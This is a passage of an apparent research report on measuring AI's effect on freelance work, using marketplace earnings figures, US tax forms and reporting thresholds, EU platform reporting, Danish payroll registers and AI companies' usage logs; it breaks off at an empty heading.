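Upwork (2025) reported that clients spent 2 percent more through its platform in the third quarter of 2025, when Stevens's series ends, than a year earlier. The firms in Stevens's sample had been cutting their marketplace spending since 2024. Both can be true because Upwork also gains new clients, while Stevens's sample cannot add new firms. The fall from 0.66 to 0.14 percent therefore does not measure demand for freelancers in general.

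The firms that had relied most on freelancers adopted AI earlier and spent more of their money on it, as one would expect if they were replacing freelance work. That makes some substitution likely. The $0.03 estimate is much less certain, because including cuts that had nothing to do with AI makes AI look cheaper. If AI caused only a third of the cuts, the same extra spending would come to $0.09 per dollar cut. Stevens does not claim that AI will reduce employment overall, and says the results are compatible with a rise in total demand for labour.

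### The marketplaces in 2026

The growth that Upwork reported in 2025 has since ended. Upwork (2026) reported that client spending and the number of active clients both fell by 4 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and its chief executive said that simpler work was still shifting towards automation. Fiverr (2026) reported much steeper falls for the same quarter and blamed AI for absorbing "high-volume, low-value, transactional tasks". Third-quarter figures are available in Upwork's remarks to investors (Upwork, 2026) and in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026), a summary of Fiverr's investor call.

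| Company and quarter | Client spending or marketplace revenue | Active clients | Annual spending per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork, Q3 2025 | Spending up 2% | 794,000 | $5,036, up 5% |
| Upwork, Q2 2026 | Spending $966 million, down 4% | 763,000, down 4% | $5,230, up 5% |
| Upwork, Q3 2026 | Spending $914 million | About 720,000 (implied) | $5,418, up 8% |
| Fiverr, Q2 2026 | Revenue $63.1 million, down 15.5% | 2.7 million, down 21.9% | $368, up 15.6% |
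| Fiverr, Q3 2026 | Revenue $55.4 million, down 24.7% | 2.4 million, down 25.8% | $373, up 12.9% |

Upwork's chief executive emphasised the record spending per client in prepared remarks, but the change in total spending has to be calculated. Upwork had 763,000 clients in June 2026 who had spent an average of $5,230 over the previous year, or $3.99 billion altogether. They spent $1.95 billion of that in the first half of 2026, which leaves $2.04 billion for the second half of 2025, or about $1.02 billion a quarter. The $914 million for the third quarter of 2026 is therefore roughly 10 percent less than a year earlier. The client count in the table comes from the same arithmetic.

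Average spending per client can rise because small clients leave. If nine clients who spend $100 each leave a platform and one who spends $1,000 stays, the average rises from $190 to $1,000, although nobody spends more. On Fiverr, total spending, calculated as the number of clients times the average, was about 16 percent lower in the year to September 2026 than in the year before.

However, Fiverr's design and programming projects worth $1,000 or more grew by around 15 percent, according to Edgeman. But projects of that size make up only 16 percent of Fiverr's volume. On Upwork, spending on freelancers with AI skills rose by 55 percent to $112 million. If Upwork counted these freelancers the same way in both years, spending on other freelancers fell by about 15 percent.

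The types of work that have declined fit the view that clients are replacing freelancers with AI. CTech (2026), an Israeli technology news site, attributes Fiverr's weak second quarter mainly to basic copywriting, simple graphic design and entry-level programming, where clients increasingly use AI instead. But both companies also describe a separate problem, which is that people who once found freelancers through a search engine now ask an AI assistant, and fewer of them reach the platform's website. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) reports that in July Fiverr's chief executive told investors that demand and traffic had slowed significantly in recent weeks, and that he connected both to new language models. By October he was describing a "funnel problem" rather than a "talent problem".

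AI causes both problems, but they affect workers differently. If a shop owner asks ChatGPT for a logo and uses the result, a designer has lost work. If the shop owner asks ChatGPT where to find a designer and hires one through a different site, Fiverr has lost a customer, but designers as a group have lost no work. Fiverr's management has a reason to prefer the second explanation, because marketing is easier to fix than falling demand for human copywriters. Data on returning clients would help separate the two explanations, because these clients already know the platform and don't depend on search. If they too were buying much less copywriting but just as much video editing, substitution would be the better explanation. Neither company's results break down returning clients' spending by type of work.

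The totals also turned late for a measure meant to give early warning. Researchers had found falling demand for writing within months of ChatGPT's release. Yet in November 2025 Fiverr (2025) was still announcing "strong" results and crediting growth in complex projects, and Upwork had just raised its forecasts. Growth in some kinds of work had masked losses in others, as it can in national employment figures. Because a platform records every transaction by category, it can detect these losses much sooner than a survey can, but the public mostly sees only the totals.

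### Who publishes the figures

Upwork and Fiverr are listed on stock exchanges and face legal penalties for misleading investors, so their basic numbers are probably accurate, but they choose which ones to emphasise. In August, Upwork reported that spending on "AI-related work" had risen by more than 22 percent. For the next quarter, it instead reported a 55 percent rise for "AI-skilled talent". The two figures may measure different things, since a freelancer with AI skills can also do ordinary work. Upwork also said that spending on jobs begun through a new connection for AI agents had grown by more than 150 percent in a month, but didn't say how much money that was.

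The platforms' totals are also becoming a less direct measure of freelance spending. Upwork now formally employs people on behalf of some clients and counts the money that passes through this service in its total volume, so some of what looks like freelance spending is spending on employees. At Fiverr, 39 percent of revenue now comes from services such as software for online shops, which is why total revenue fell by 15.8 percent in the third quarter while marketplace revenue fell by 24.7 percent. Spending on the marketplace itself is therefore a better indicator than total revenue.

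Ramp does not run a freelance marketplace, but it benefits from striking findings because they advertise its data. It wrote in its article on the study that "Ramp data will be particularly critical" to this kind of research. Outsiders cannot repeat Stevens's analysis without access to Ramp's records, whereas anyone can download the household survey. A private source can also disappear. Fiverr was worth about $417 million in July 2026, so a larger company could easily buy it, and a private owner would not have to publish quarterly results.

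### Work outside the platforms

Upwork and Fiverr together handle roughly $5 billion of client spending a year worldwide, while Americans alone earn more than $10 trillion a year in wages. A market this small can still provide an early signal, but its size makes it important to know whether platform freelancers resemble other freelancers. They may not, because a client who posts a $100 task for strangers to bid on probably knows less about the freelancer, and is less attached to her, than a client who has worked with the same designer for ten years.

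Readers of Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*, the newsletter version of Ramp's article, raised this objection in the comments. One suggested that marketplaces represent only the bottom of the freelance market. A commenter also wrote that most companies they know have hired more contractors over the past two years because they are under pressure to keep staff numbers low. This is anecdotal, but if it is true more widely, anyone relying on the marketplaces' figures would conclude that freelancing was declining when the larger part of it was growing.

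Even perfect platform records would show little about how freelancers are doing, because they leave out income earned elsewhere. Suppose an illustrator used to earn $3,000 a month through Upwork and $1,000 from private clients. Two years later she earns $1,000 through Upwork and $3,000 privately. Upwork's records would show her earnings falling by two thirds, although her total income had not changed. They would show the same fall if she had found no new private work and her total income had halved. The companies' headline figures are less detailed still. They cover the number of clients and what clients spend, but not how many freelancers share the money or where those freelancers live. When an American firm stops buying on Upwork, the person who loses the work may be in Manila, outside the coverage of any American survey.

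Readers of the newsletter also suggested comparing the marketplace figures with the number of 1099 forms, which US businesses file with the tax authority to report what they paid contractors. The comparison could show whether work that left the marketplaces had disappeared or moved elsewhere.

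## The case for tax and registry records

The 1099 forms go to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Each of these information returns records who received the money and how much. The freelancer gets a copy, and the IRS compares the form with the income she declares.

These records should be good at showing losses that surveys miss. If freelance illustrators worked the same hours for 40 percent less money, the payments on their forms would fall by about 40 percent. The IRS should also hold forms on most freelance writers, because the records aren't a sample like the household survey, which reaches very few of them. Survey answers about gig work also change with the wording of the question, but a form doesn't depend on whether the freelancer thinks of her work as a job.

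Tax records have gaps even within the formal economy. The IRS's *Instructions for Forms 1099-MISC and 1099-NEC* (2026) require a form only for payments made in the course of business, so a couple who hire a wedding photographer file nothing. Payments to corporations are mostly exempt, so a designer who incorporates can stop appearing on the forms while doing the same work for the same clients. If a client pays by card or through certain platforms, the card processor or platform reports the payment instead, on a different form, and platforms must report only above a much higher threshold.

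### Counting platform workers

In *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) used the full set of US tax records to count people who work through platforms. They listed more than 90 companies that arrange work, leaving out those that mainly help people sell goods or rent out property, and counted everyone who received a 1099 from a listed company. A courier who describes himself as a student still counts, because the delivery company filed a form in his name.

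The number tripled from 1.84 million in 2019 to 5.56 million in 2023. (A February 2025 draft by Garin and colleagues put the 2023 figure at 5.8 million.) It rose by about 1.2 million in 2020 and 1.9 million in 2021, and did not fall when the pandemic ended. Transport and delivery platforms accounted for nearly all the increase.

The tripling is therefore very weak evidence about the freelancers whom AI threatens most. Writers and designers who find clients online, together with online tutors and telehealth workers, make up only a small share of the total, so a collapse in online copywriting would barely affect it.

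Job losses could even increase the number of platform workers, for example if AI pushed copywriters into delivering food. Garin and colleagues found that more people moved into platform work from industries where more employees claimed unemployment benefits in 2020. This is only a correlation between industries, but it fits earlier research on people who turn to gig work after losing a job. A marketplace's own records would miss the copywriter's move because they stop when she leaves. Tax records could reveal it if researchers followed individuals, because the same taxpayer number appears on the forms from her old clients and on the one from the delivery app.

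### Filling the gap left by high thresholds

US platforms report workers' pay on two main forms. The 1099-NEC, which replaced a box on the older 1099-MISC in 2020, had a threshold of $600 a year throughout the study period. Companies that count as intermediaries between buyers and sellers can use the 1099-K, which they must file only if a worker receives more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions. Most large platforms used to send a 1099-K to every worker anyway. In 2017 some stopped doing so, and nearly a million workers a year disappeared from the federal records.

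Massachusetts and Vermont gave the researchers a way to estimate how many were missing. From 2017 both states required platforms to report anyone who received $600 or more, and both share their data with the IRS. The method assumes that the missing part of the workforce grew at the same rate elsewhere as it did in these states:

$$\hat{A}_t = B_t \times \frac{A_{2016}}{B_{2016}} \times \frac{r_t}{r_{2016}}$$

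Here $A$ is the national number of people with any 1099 for contract work, $B$ is the number with one other than a 1099-K, and $r$ is the ratio of the same two counts in Massachusetts and Vermont. The term $\hat{A}_t$ estimates what $A$ would have been in year $t$ if platforms had kept reporting small amounts.

Suppose the national ratio was 1.10 in 2016, and the ratio in the two states then rose from 1.20 to 1.26, or by 5 percent. The estimated national ratio is 1.10 times 1.05, or 1.155. If 16 million people have a form other than a 1099-K, the estimate is about 18.5 million contract workers. If the federal forms show only 17.6 million, about 0.9 million are missing. The researchers make a similar correction to the size of the whole workforce, so they can express contract workers as a share of it.

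The assumption is reasonable for a short period. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2021* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) showed that platform work was more common in the two states than elsewhere but grew in parallel with the rest of the country until 2016. But its state data end in 2018, and the researchers did not expect the pattern to hold after 2019.

The tripling is therefore based on uncorrected counts. Delivery companies mostly use the 1099-NEC, so the records should capture the surge fairly well, but the starting point is less certain. If a million ride-hailing drivers were missing from the 2019 count and all of them later moved to delivery, the true count would have doubled, from about 2.8 million to 5.6 million. If they quit instead, the forms would not show their departure.

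The correction matters even more for the trend in all contract work. In the raw data, the share of the workforce with any 1099 for such work rose from 10.8 percent in 2018 to 11.3 percent in 2023. Adding the missing platform workers raises the 2018 figure to 11.2 percent, which removes most of the growth. The 2023 figure is uncorrected, so the true growth could be larger.

### Contractors outside the platforms

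Contract work outside the platforms shrank. Garin and colleagues counted contractors who received a 1099 and also filed Schedule C, the part of a tax return where self-employed people report business income. Their number fell 11.5 percent, from 13.7 million in 2018 to 12.1 million in 2023.

Nearly all of this fall had happened by 2020, which is too early to attribute it to AI. The number recovered slightly in 2021 and then dropped by 427,000 over the next two years, but contractors who listed their industry as retail account for 273,000 of that drop. Without retail, the number fell by 1.3 percent from 2021 to 2023.

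The industries that contain most of the exposed freelancers did not shrink in those two years. Translators, graphic designers and programmers generally file under professional services, which also includes lawyers and accountants and grew by 0.8 percent. Arts and entertainment, which includes independent writers, grew by 15 percent, probably in large part because live performance was recovering from the pandemic. Both groups are too broad for their growth to rule out a fall in copywriting. The published table also counts people and separates them only by whether their profit is above or below $15,000, so it would not change if a writer's income fell from $60,000 to $40,000. A study of AI should use the underlying records, which contain the amounts.

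### Self-employment that exists only on paper

According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the share of American workers reporting self-employment income on their tax returns rose by about 20 percent after 2000, peaking at just under 12 percent in 2014, while surveys showed no increase. A study of self-employment in tax data examined this discrepancy. The obvious explanation was that surveys were missing a boom in gig work.

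*New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?* (Garin, Jackson and Koustas, 2025) found that the rise in reported self-employment was mostly not due to gig work. If it had been, payments reported by firms should have risen too, but those payments did not account for the rise. The increase came mainly from low earners who reported self-employment income themselves and stood to gain from doing so.

Some people could gain by reporting extra self-employment income, because the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, at first grows with earnings. In this range, a parent with one child gets 34 cents of credit for each extra dollar earned. If she reports another $1,000 from babysitting, she owes about $141 in self-employment tax but receives about $316 more in credit, so reporting it leaves her about $175 better off, whether or not she did any babysitting.

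The researchers used the birth dates of first children to separate changes in reporting from changes in work. Parents of a child born in late December can claim the larger credit for the whole year, while parents of a child born in early January have to wait. Both groups have done the year's work by then, so any sudden difference in what they report must come from reporting, not work. The 2024 version by Garin and colleagues describes a large increase in self-reported self-employment among parents with an incentive to report more. There was no effect among parents without that incentive or on the payments that firms reported.

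The 2022 version of *New gig work or changes in reporting?* attributed as much as 59 percent of the growth in self-employment rates, and all of their tendency to rise in recessions, to changes in reporting. The recession finding matters more for early warning. If AI reduced people's wages, more of them would fall into the income range where they gain financially by reporting self-employment, and tax returns could show freelancing growing while real demand for it fell.

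When tax returns and surveys differ, the surveys may be right. Forms filed by payers avoid this problem, but they leave out contractors whose customers are private individuals.

### The new US thresholds

The forms will soon become less informative because a 2025 law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, raised the threshold for reporting payments to contractors from $600 to $2,000 per payer. The change applies to payments made from 2026, and the first forms under it are due at the start of February 2027. The threshold may rise with inflation from 2027.

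Three invented cases show what it does to the data:

| Payments in the year | Forms at $600 | Forms at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An editor receives $1,800 from each of five clients | Five forms, $9,000 in total | None |
| A translator receives $2,400 from her only client | One form, $2,400 | One form, $2,400 |
| The next year, the same client pays her $1,900 | One form, $1,900 | None |

The editor earns a modest freelance income but would not appear in the new forms. The translator's pay falls by 21 percent, but anyone counting forms would conclude that she had stopped working. The old threshold applied to 2025, so a comparison of 2025 with 2026 that ignored the change would make many freelancers seem to stop working just as concern about AI was growing.

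Researchers can avoid the false drop by ignoring payments below $2,000 in earlier years too. This makes the years comparable but discards small jobs, the ones Fiverr says it is losing to AI. A pay cut that takes a freelancer below the threshold would also still look like an exit. Freelancers still owe tax on income that no form covers, so some of it will appear on Schedule C. But only about 55 percent of platform workers who received a 1099 in 2023 reported self-employment on a tax return, down from about 70 percent in 2018. People who get no form are presumably even less likely to report it.

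The same law reversed a reform that would have made platform data much better. Congress had lowered the 1099-K threshold to $600 in 2021. The IRS kept delaying the change, but Garin and colleagues expected in early 2025 that the gap would soon close. That October the IRS (2025) confirmed that the law had retroactively restored the limits of $20,000 and 200 transactions. The IRS's *Calendar Year Projections of Information and Withholding Documents for the United States* (2025) cut the forecast for 1099-K forms filed in 2026 from 33.5 million to 13.3 million. Most 1099-Ks go to small businesses that take card payments, so the drop does not show how many gig workers are missing from the data.

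For skilled freelancers, the 200-transaction threshold may matter more than the $20,000 one. A driver can pass 200 rides in a few weeks, but a programmer who earns $90,000 through a marketplace in 30 payments stays well below the threshold. A marketplace that counts as an intermediary therefore need not report her. If she takes her clients off the platform, each business that pays her $2,000 or more has to file a 1099-NEC. She would then appear in the data as a new freelancer, although she is doing the same work for the same people. This makes it harder to use 1099s to check whether work that left Upwork or Fiverr has moved elsewhere.

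### Platform reporting in the European Union

The European Union, by contrast, has required platforms to report what they pay sellers since 2023, under a 2021 directive known as DAC7. These sellers include people who sell their labour, online or in person. Platforms give a tax authority each seller's identity, the amount paid in each quarter, the number of transactions and the fees deducted. Platforms based outside the EU generally have to report their EU sellers as well. Reports are due by the end of January, and the authority that receives them passes them to the countries where the sellers live.

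DAC7 exempts small sellers of goods, but not small sellers of services. A designer who earns €300 through a platform and a programmer who receives 30 large payments should therefore both appear in the records. The quarterly amounts would show roughly when a freelancer's income began to fall, but only after the year had ended.

These records alone would provide little evidence about AI. They group couriers and translators together as personal services and leave out freelancers who deal with clients directly. The directive exists to collect tax, so whether statisticians can use the data depends largely on national rules. Still, the records show who earns what through platforms far better than the American ones do.

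### Slow data without occupations

Garin and colleagues extracted their 2023 data in September 2025 and published in June 2026, two and a half years after 2023 ended. The IRS receives most contractor forms within weeks after the year ends, so a simple annual count could appear much sooner. But if a copywriter lost her clients in February 2026, the forms for that year would still arrive almost a year later and would not show the month she lost them.

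Tax records can also be incomplete because of processing failures. During the pandemic, the IRS never fully processed the paper forms for 2019. Electronic forms were unaffected, so researchers used the usual ratio of all forms to electronic ones to estimate that the true total was about 1.3 times the recorded one. Without this correction, the count would have been almost a quarter too low, which could be mistaken for a drop in freelance work in a year when nothing unusual had happened to freelancers.

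The lack of occupation data in tax records is a worse problem for studying AI. A 1099 can show that a publisher paid someone $8,000, but not whether that person translated a book or repaired the roof. Schedule C has an industry code, which the taxpayer chooses. The new 1099s have a box for an occupation code, but it covers only tipped jobs such as bartending, not jobs such as copywriting.

Records of ordinary wages have similar gaps. US employers report each employee's pay every quarter to the state agency that runs unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau combines these reports to follow workers between jobs. The reports arrive sooner than annual tax returns and cover far more workers than any survey. But they omit contractors, and most states collect neither occupation nor hours. If an employee's pay fell by half, the records in those states would not show whether her employer had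 cut her hours or her hourly rate.

### What Denmark can measure

Denmark's tax authorities compile a register of employees that avoids most of these problems. It has recorded earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every job, every month since 2008. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked the register to surveys that asked workers whether they used AI chatbots and what their employers thought of chatbot use.

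Statistics Denmark can write to every resident through a digital mailbox and has records of where each person works. It chose workplaces at random within 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism, software development and customer support, and invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024. About 25,000 answered each time. It invited them by national identity number, so the researchers could match each person's answers to their pay.

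In the 2024 survey, 43 percent of workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and 6 percent said it banned them. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and offered training, 93 percent had used one at work. Humlum and Vestergaard then compared changes in earnings and hours since November 2022 between users and non-users, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not.

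The latest version of the study found no effect on average earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had ruled out effects above 1 percent, so the latest estimate is slightly less precise, but the conclusion is the same.

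The result on young workers is the most useful for interpreting American data. Early-career employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark, much as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in US payroll records, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. A researcher comparing only occupations could easily have attributed the fall to employers' use of AI. AI could still have contributed, because firms might hire fewer beginners in anticipation of what it will do, whether or not they use it yet.

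Work did change in ways that earnings and hours did not show. Some users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, and 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of the job. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and those who did had faster earnings growth than other workers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary of the study by its publisher, RFBerlin, concludes that researchers need both registers and surveys. Registers miss changes within jobs, while surveys may exaggerate AI's effects, because people who report saving time often earn the same as before.

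The study is strong evidence that chatbots had not reduced their users' pay by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about AI as a whole. The models have improved a lot since then, and comparing users with non-users misses any effect that both groups share. For example, if companies that once hired marketing agencies began writing their own advertisements with AI, the agencies would lose business whether or not their staff used chatbots.

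The register also covers only employees. A Danish publisher that encouraged chatbot use and stopped commissioning freelance illustrators would appear in the study as a firm that had adopted AI without reducing employment.

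## The case for logs of AI use

AI companies keep usage logs, which are records of what people ask their models to do. If the Danish publisher replaced its illustrators with AI, its requests for images would appear in the logs of the company that runs the model. Logs can record a task when someone gives it to AI, while surveys, payment data and tax forms mostly record what happens to workers afterwards.

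Anthropic calls the measures it derives from its logs "a leading indicator of AI's potential economic impacts". Firms will usually try AI on a few tasks before they change whom they hire, so AI use should appear in the logs well before any job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory hope that their measure, which uses these logs, could identify vulnerable jobs before displacement is visible. Logs are also available far sooner than tax records. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) used sessions from as late as early June, and Anthropic can now track use by the hour.

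### From a conversation to a statistic

A language model reads the conversations in these logs. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) explains that it asks Claude questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether the conversation was for work and how much Claude decided by itself. OpenAI likewise states that its researchers did not read users' messages. According to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, OpenAI's 2025 study reported results only for groups of at least 100 users.

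The next step is to match each conversation to a kind of work. Most studies use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists nearly 19,000 tasks across 923 occupations. Anthropic's classifier assigns each conversation to one task, and so in effect to one occupation. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of its Copilot chatbot, instead uses 332 broader activities and can match a conversation to several of them. More than thirty occupations have their own programming tasks, and the researchers could not tell which of these occupations a user belonged to.

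Anthropic then separates automation from assistance, which it calls augmentation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the five patterns it uses:

| Pattern | What the user does | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives Claude a task to complete alone | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Gives Claude a task and makes small corrections | Automation |
| Iteration | Develops a piece of work together with Claude | Assistance |
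| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Assistance |
| Validation | Asks Claude to critique or edit the user's own work | Assistance |

In data from August 2025, about 40 percent of requests in the Claude app counted as automation, compared with 70 percent of requests through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Automation can be hard to distinguish from assistance. Asking Claude to edit something you wrote counts as validation, a form of assistance, but Anthropic's June report gives "edit this email…make it more casual" as an example of a feedback loop, a form of automation.

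### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory turn these labels into a score for each occupation, which they call observed exposure. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write out the formula. In slightly simplified notation, the score for task $i$ is:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[u_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times \alpha_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the number of work-related uses of Claude in the sample that match the task. The rating $\beta_i$ comes from a 2023 study in which GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. It is 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Each bracketed condition equals 1 if it holds and 0 otherwise. The factor $\alpha_i$ is 0.5 if people use Claude only as an assistant and rises to 1 if all the use is automated. An occupation's score is the average over its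 tasks, weighted by Claude's estimate of the share of working time each one takes.

Suppose copywriters spend 50 percent of their time on product descriptions, which people have Claude write outright. They spend 30 percent on advertising campaigns, where people use Claude as an assistant, and 20 percent meeting clients, where nobody uses it. The occupation's observed exposure is:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.65$$

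A score of 0.65 does not mean that AI does 65 percent of copywriters' work, because once a task has 100 uses in the sample, or about 0.0025 percent of traffic, further use does not raise its score. Copywriting would score 0.65 whether a small minority of copywriters or all of them used Claude in this way. The score shows which tasks people use AI for, but an early-warning indicator also needs to show how widely they use it. The scores also depend on the sample size. If Anthropic sampled twice as many conversations and still required 100 uses, more tasks would qualify even if nobody had changed how they worked.

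In computing and mathematics, Massenkoff and McCrory found observed exposure of 33 percent and theoretical feasibility of 94 percent. They conclude that AI is far from reaching its potential, but part of the gap arises because their measure gives half weight to tasks where AI only assists. If people used Claude for every feasible task but always as an assistant, the score would be about 50 percent. A score of 33 percent could mean that people automate tasks taking up a third of working time, or that they get help with tasks taking up two thirds of it.

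Among individual occupations, computer programmers scored 75 percent and data entry keyers 67 percent. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), the share of jobs in which people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks rose from 36 percent in January 2025 to 49 percent in February 2026.

Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6 percent of tasks score above zero. Some zeros are surely misleading. GPT-4 rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude doing it. A pharmacy could be using a specialised product for this, as many lawyers do for their tasks. A task also scores zero if GPT-4 rated it infeasible in 2023, however often people now use Claude for it. Such tasks made up only 3 percent of Claude's use, so the rule has excluded little so far, but it will exclude more as models become able to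 do more of the tasks that GPT-4 rated infeasible.

### Where the companies' figures disagree

OpenAI and Microsoft have published usage studies of their own, with quite different results.

| Product and date of study | What it counts | User's occupation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, June 2026 | Whole conversations, sampled daily | Known only for people who took a survey | Explanations are 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, code and technical work about a sixth |
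| ChatGPT, 2025 | Single messages | Known for some users | Writing is 40% of work messages, programming 4.2% of messages |
| ChatGPT, July 2026 | 800,000 single work messages | Reported by the user | 43.5% of occupation-specific messages concern another occupation's tasks |
| Copilot, 2025 | 200,000 conversations from 2024 | Unknown | People mostly want to gather information and write |

The logs differ most clearly on programming. Gizmodo reported that it made up about 4 percent of ChatGPT messages in June 2025. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical tasks, a somewhat wider category, account for 32 percent of conversations in the Claude app and 52 percent of API use. Tomlinson and colleagues also found much less computing work on Copilot than on Claude. Someone would worry mainly about programmers if they relied on Anthropic's logs, but about people who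 write if they relied on OpenAI's.

The companies' users also differ in how much of their use is for work. On weekdays, about 35 percent of Claude conversations are personal. The share of ChatGPT messages about work fell from 47 percent in June 2024 to 27 percent a year later. The number of work messages may still have grown. If total messages doubled over that year, work messages rose by about 15 percent.

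*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot with a survey in which US workers reported the tasks they used AI for. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. One reason is that the classifiers that sort conversations by task usually have no information about the user's job, so they put too many conversations into tasks with generic names. They assigned more than 15 percent of ChatGPT messages to "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. For example, when a lawyer uses AI to edit a contract, the classifier labels the work as editing instead of legal drafting.

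Even perfect classification would not turn counts of conversations into rates of adoption. As Bick and colleagues write it, the number of chats about task $t$ is:

$$C_t = \omega_t \times a_t \times n_t$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the amount of that work in the economy, $a_t$ is the share of it done with AI, and $n_t$ is the number of chats each piece of work takes. If chats about product descriptions double, shops may be ordering more descriptions, more writers may have adopted AI, or the same writers may be asking for more drafts.

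The unit of counting can distort $n_t$ badly. Anthropic's June report found that a typical conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds in its chat products but only one prompt in Claude Code, a tool that works more independently. A company that counted messages would record 13 times as much activity for the post written in chat, even though a person did more of the work on it.

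### A faster freelancer or a lost client

Even if the companies agreed on a method, their logs would rarely show who had lost work. Suppose someone asks Claude for a fifty-word description of a kettle. The request may come from a freelance copywriter who wants to finish an order sooner, or from a retailer's employee who would otherwise have ordered the description from the copywriter. The text could be identical in both cases, and the classifier could assign both requests to the same task.

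The automation label does not solve this, and it could even rank the two cases in the wrong order. An experienced copywriter may give one precise instruction and polish the result herself, which counts as automation. The retailer's employee may need a dozen attempts to get the tone right, which counts as assistance and receives half the weight. The formula would then give more weight to the copywriter, who kept her client, than to the retailer, which dropped its freelancer. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) points out that the label is based only on the conversations, not on what happens next in the workflow.

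Tomlinson and colleagues take the more promising approach of classifying the user's goal separately from what the AI does. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI is training them to use it, which a colleague might otherwise have done. The two sets of activities did not overlap in 40 percent of conversations. The goal and the action are often the same when people ask for a piece of writing, so the method helps least with copywriters. The researchers also stress that they have no data on what firms did afterwards. If AI makes programmers 50 percent more productive, a company could hire fewer of them, or it could take on more ambitious projects and hire more.

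Logs are more useful when they can be linked to the user's occupation. In *Work at the Frontier*, a report for OpenAI, Chin and Richmond (2026) linked ChatGPT messages to the job each user had reported. When people outside marketing asked for help with marketing, 25 percent of their messages were about promotional materials such as adverts and social media posts. A salesperson who writes her own advert with ChatGPT may be doing work that a copywriter used to do. Among people with typical levels of use, 18.9 percent of messages in the smallest workplace accounts were about work outside the user's occupation, compared with 16.3 percent in the largest. This difference is consistent with people turning to AI when they have no specialist to ask.

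But the salesperson might have written the advert herself or done without one rather than hire someone. Chin and Richmond do not know whether people used the output or whether a specialist checked it.

Anthropic has come closest to asking what people have stopped buying from others because of AI. In the survey it linked to usage logs, 27 percent of about 9,700 respondents reported saving money on services they would otherwise have to buy. This is direct evidence that some people buy less from others because of AI. However, the respondents were regular Claude users, roughly 30 percent of them worked in computing or mathematics, and the published figure does not separate services such as copywriting and tax advice. The logs would be much more useful for this purpose if the survey also asked which services respondents had stopped buying, and from whom.

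### Missing users and unpublished data

Each company's logs also cover only its own customers. Computing and mathematical workers' share of conversations in the Claude app is more than nine times their share of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8 percent of jobs but account for 0.7 percent of conversations.

Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of usage data matters by running the same analysis of employment from 2015 to 2024 ten times, changing only the usage data in the exposure score. The estimated fall in employment varied by a factor of 1.9. With the oldest data from the Claude app, workers in occupations one standard deviation more exposed were 0.12 percentage points less likely to be employed after ChatGPT's release. With the newest data, the figure was 0.22 points. When they used API data instead of app data, the estimate became positive, but the positive results were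 not statistically significant.

They then adjusted the scores so that each occupation counted according to its share of the workforce. The estimate based on Anthropic's data shrank by 93 percent and became indistinguishable from zero. The estimate based on data from Copilot, whose users resemble the workforce more closely, shrank by 42 percent and remained significant. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries among the most exposed occupations.

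This correction may go too far. Programmers use Claude heavily partly because it is good at programming, so removing their extra use also removes some information about exposure. Yin and Ogut treat observed exposure as proportional to an occupation's share of conversations, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory's formula does not count any use beyond the first 100 cases. Still, an estimate that nearly doubles when a newer release replaces an older one is a poor basis for a warning.

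These companies have no logs of downloadable models that firms run on their own computers. Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of the work now happens in long sessions in which Claude acts with little supervision. The O\*NET task list describes how occupations divided work in the past, and Chin and Richmond warn that measures relying on it will drift away from how people actually work. If checking AI drafts became a job of its own, the classifier would have to assign it to an older task.

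The companies also decide what the public can see. Google has studied Gemini use but not released its task-level data, and Microsoft has not updated the Copilot data, which end in September 2024. Anthropic has been more open, and Yin and Ogut needed its published files to criticise its measure. But outsiders cannot reclassify the original conversations to see whether a different method would change the result. Publication is also much slower than collection. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic still listed its Index as last updated on 26 June.

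### Does use predict lost work?

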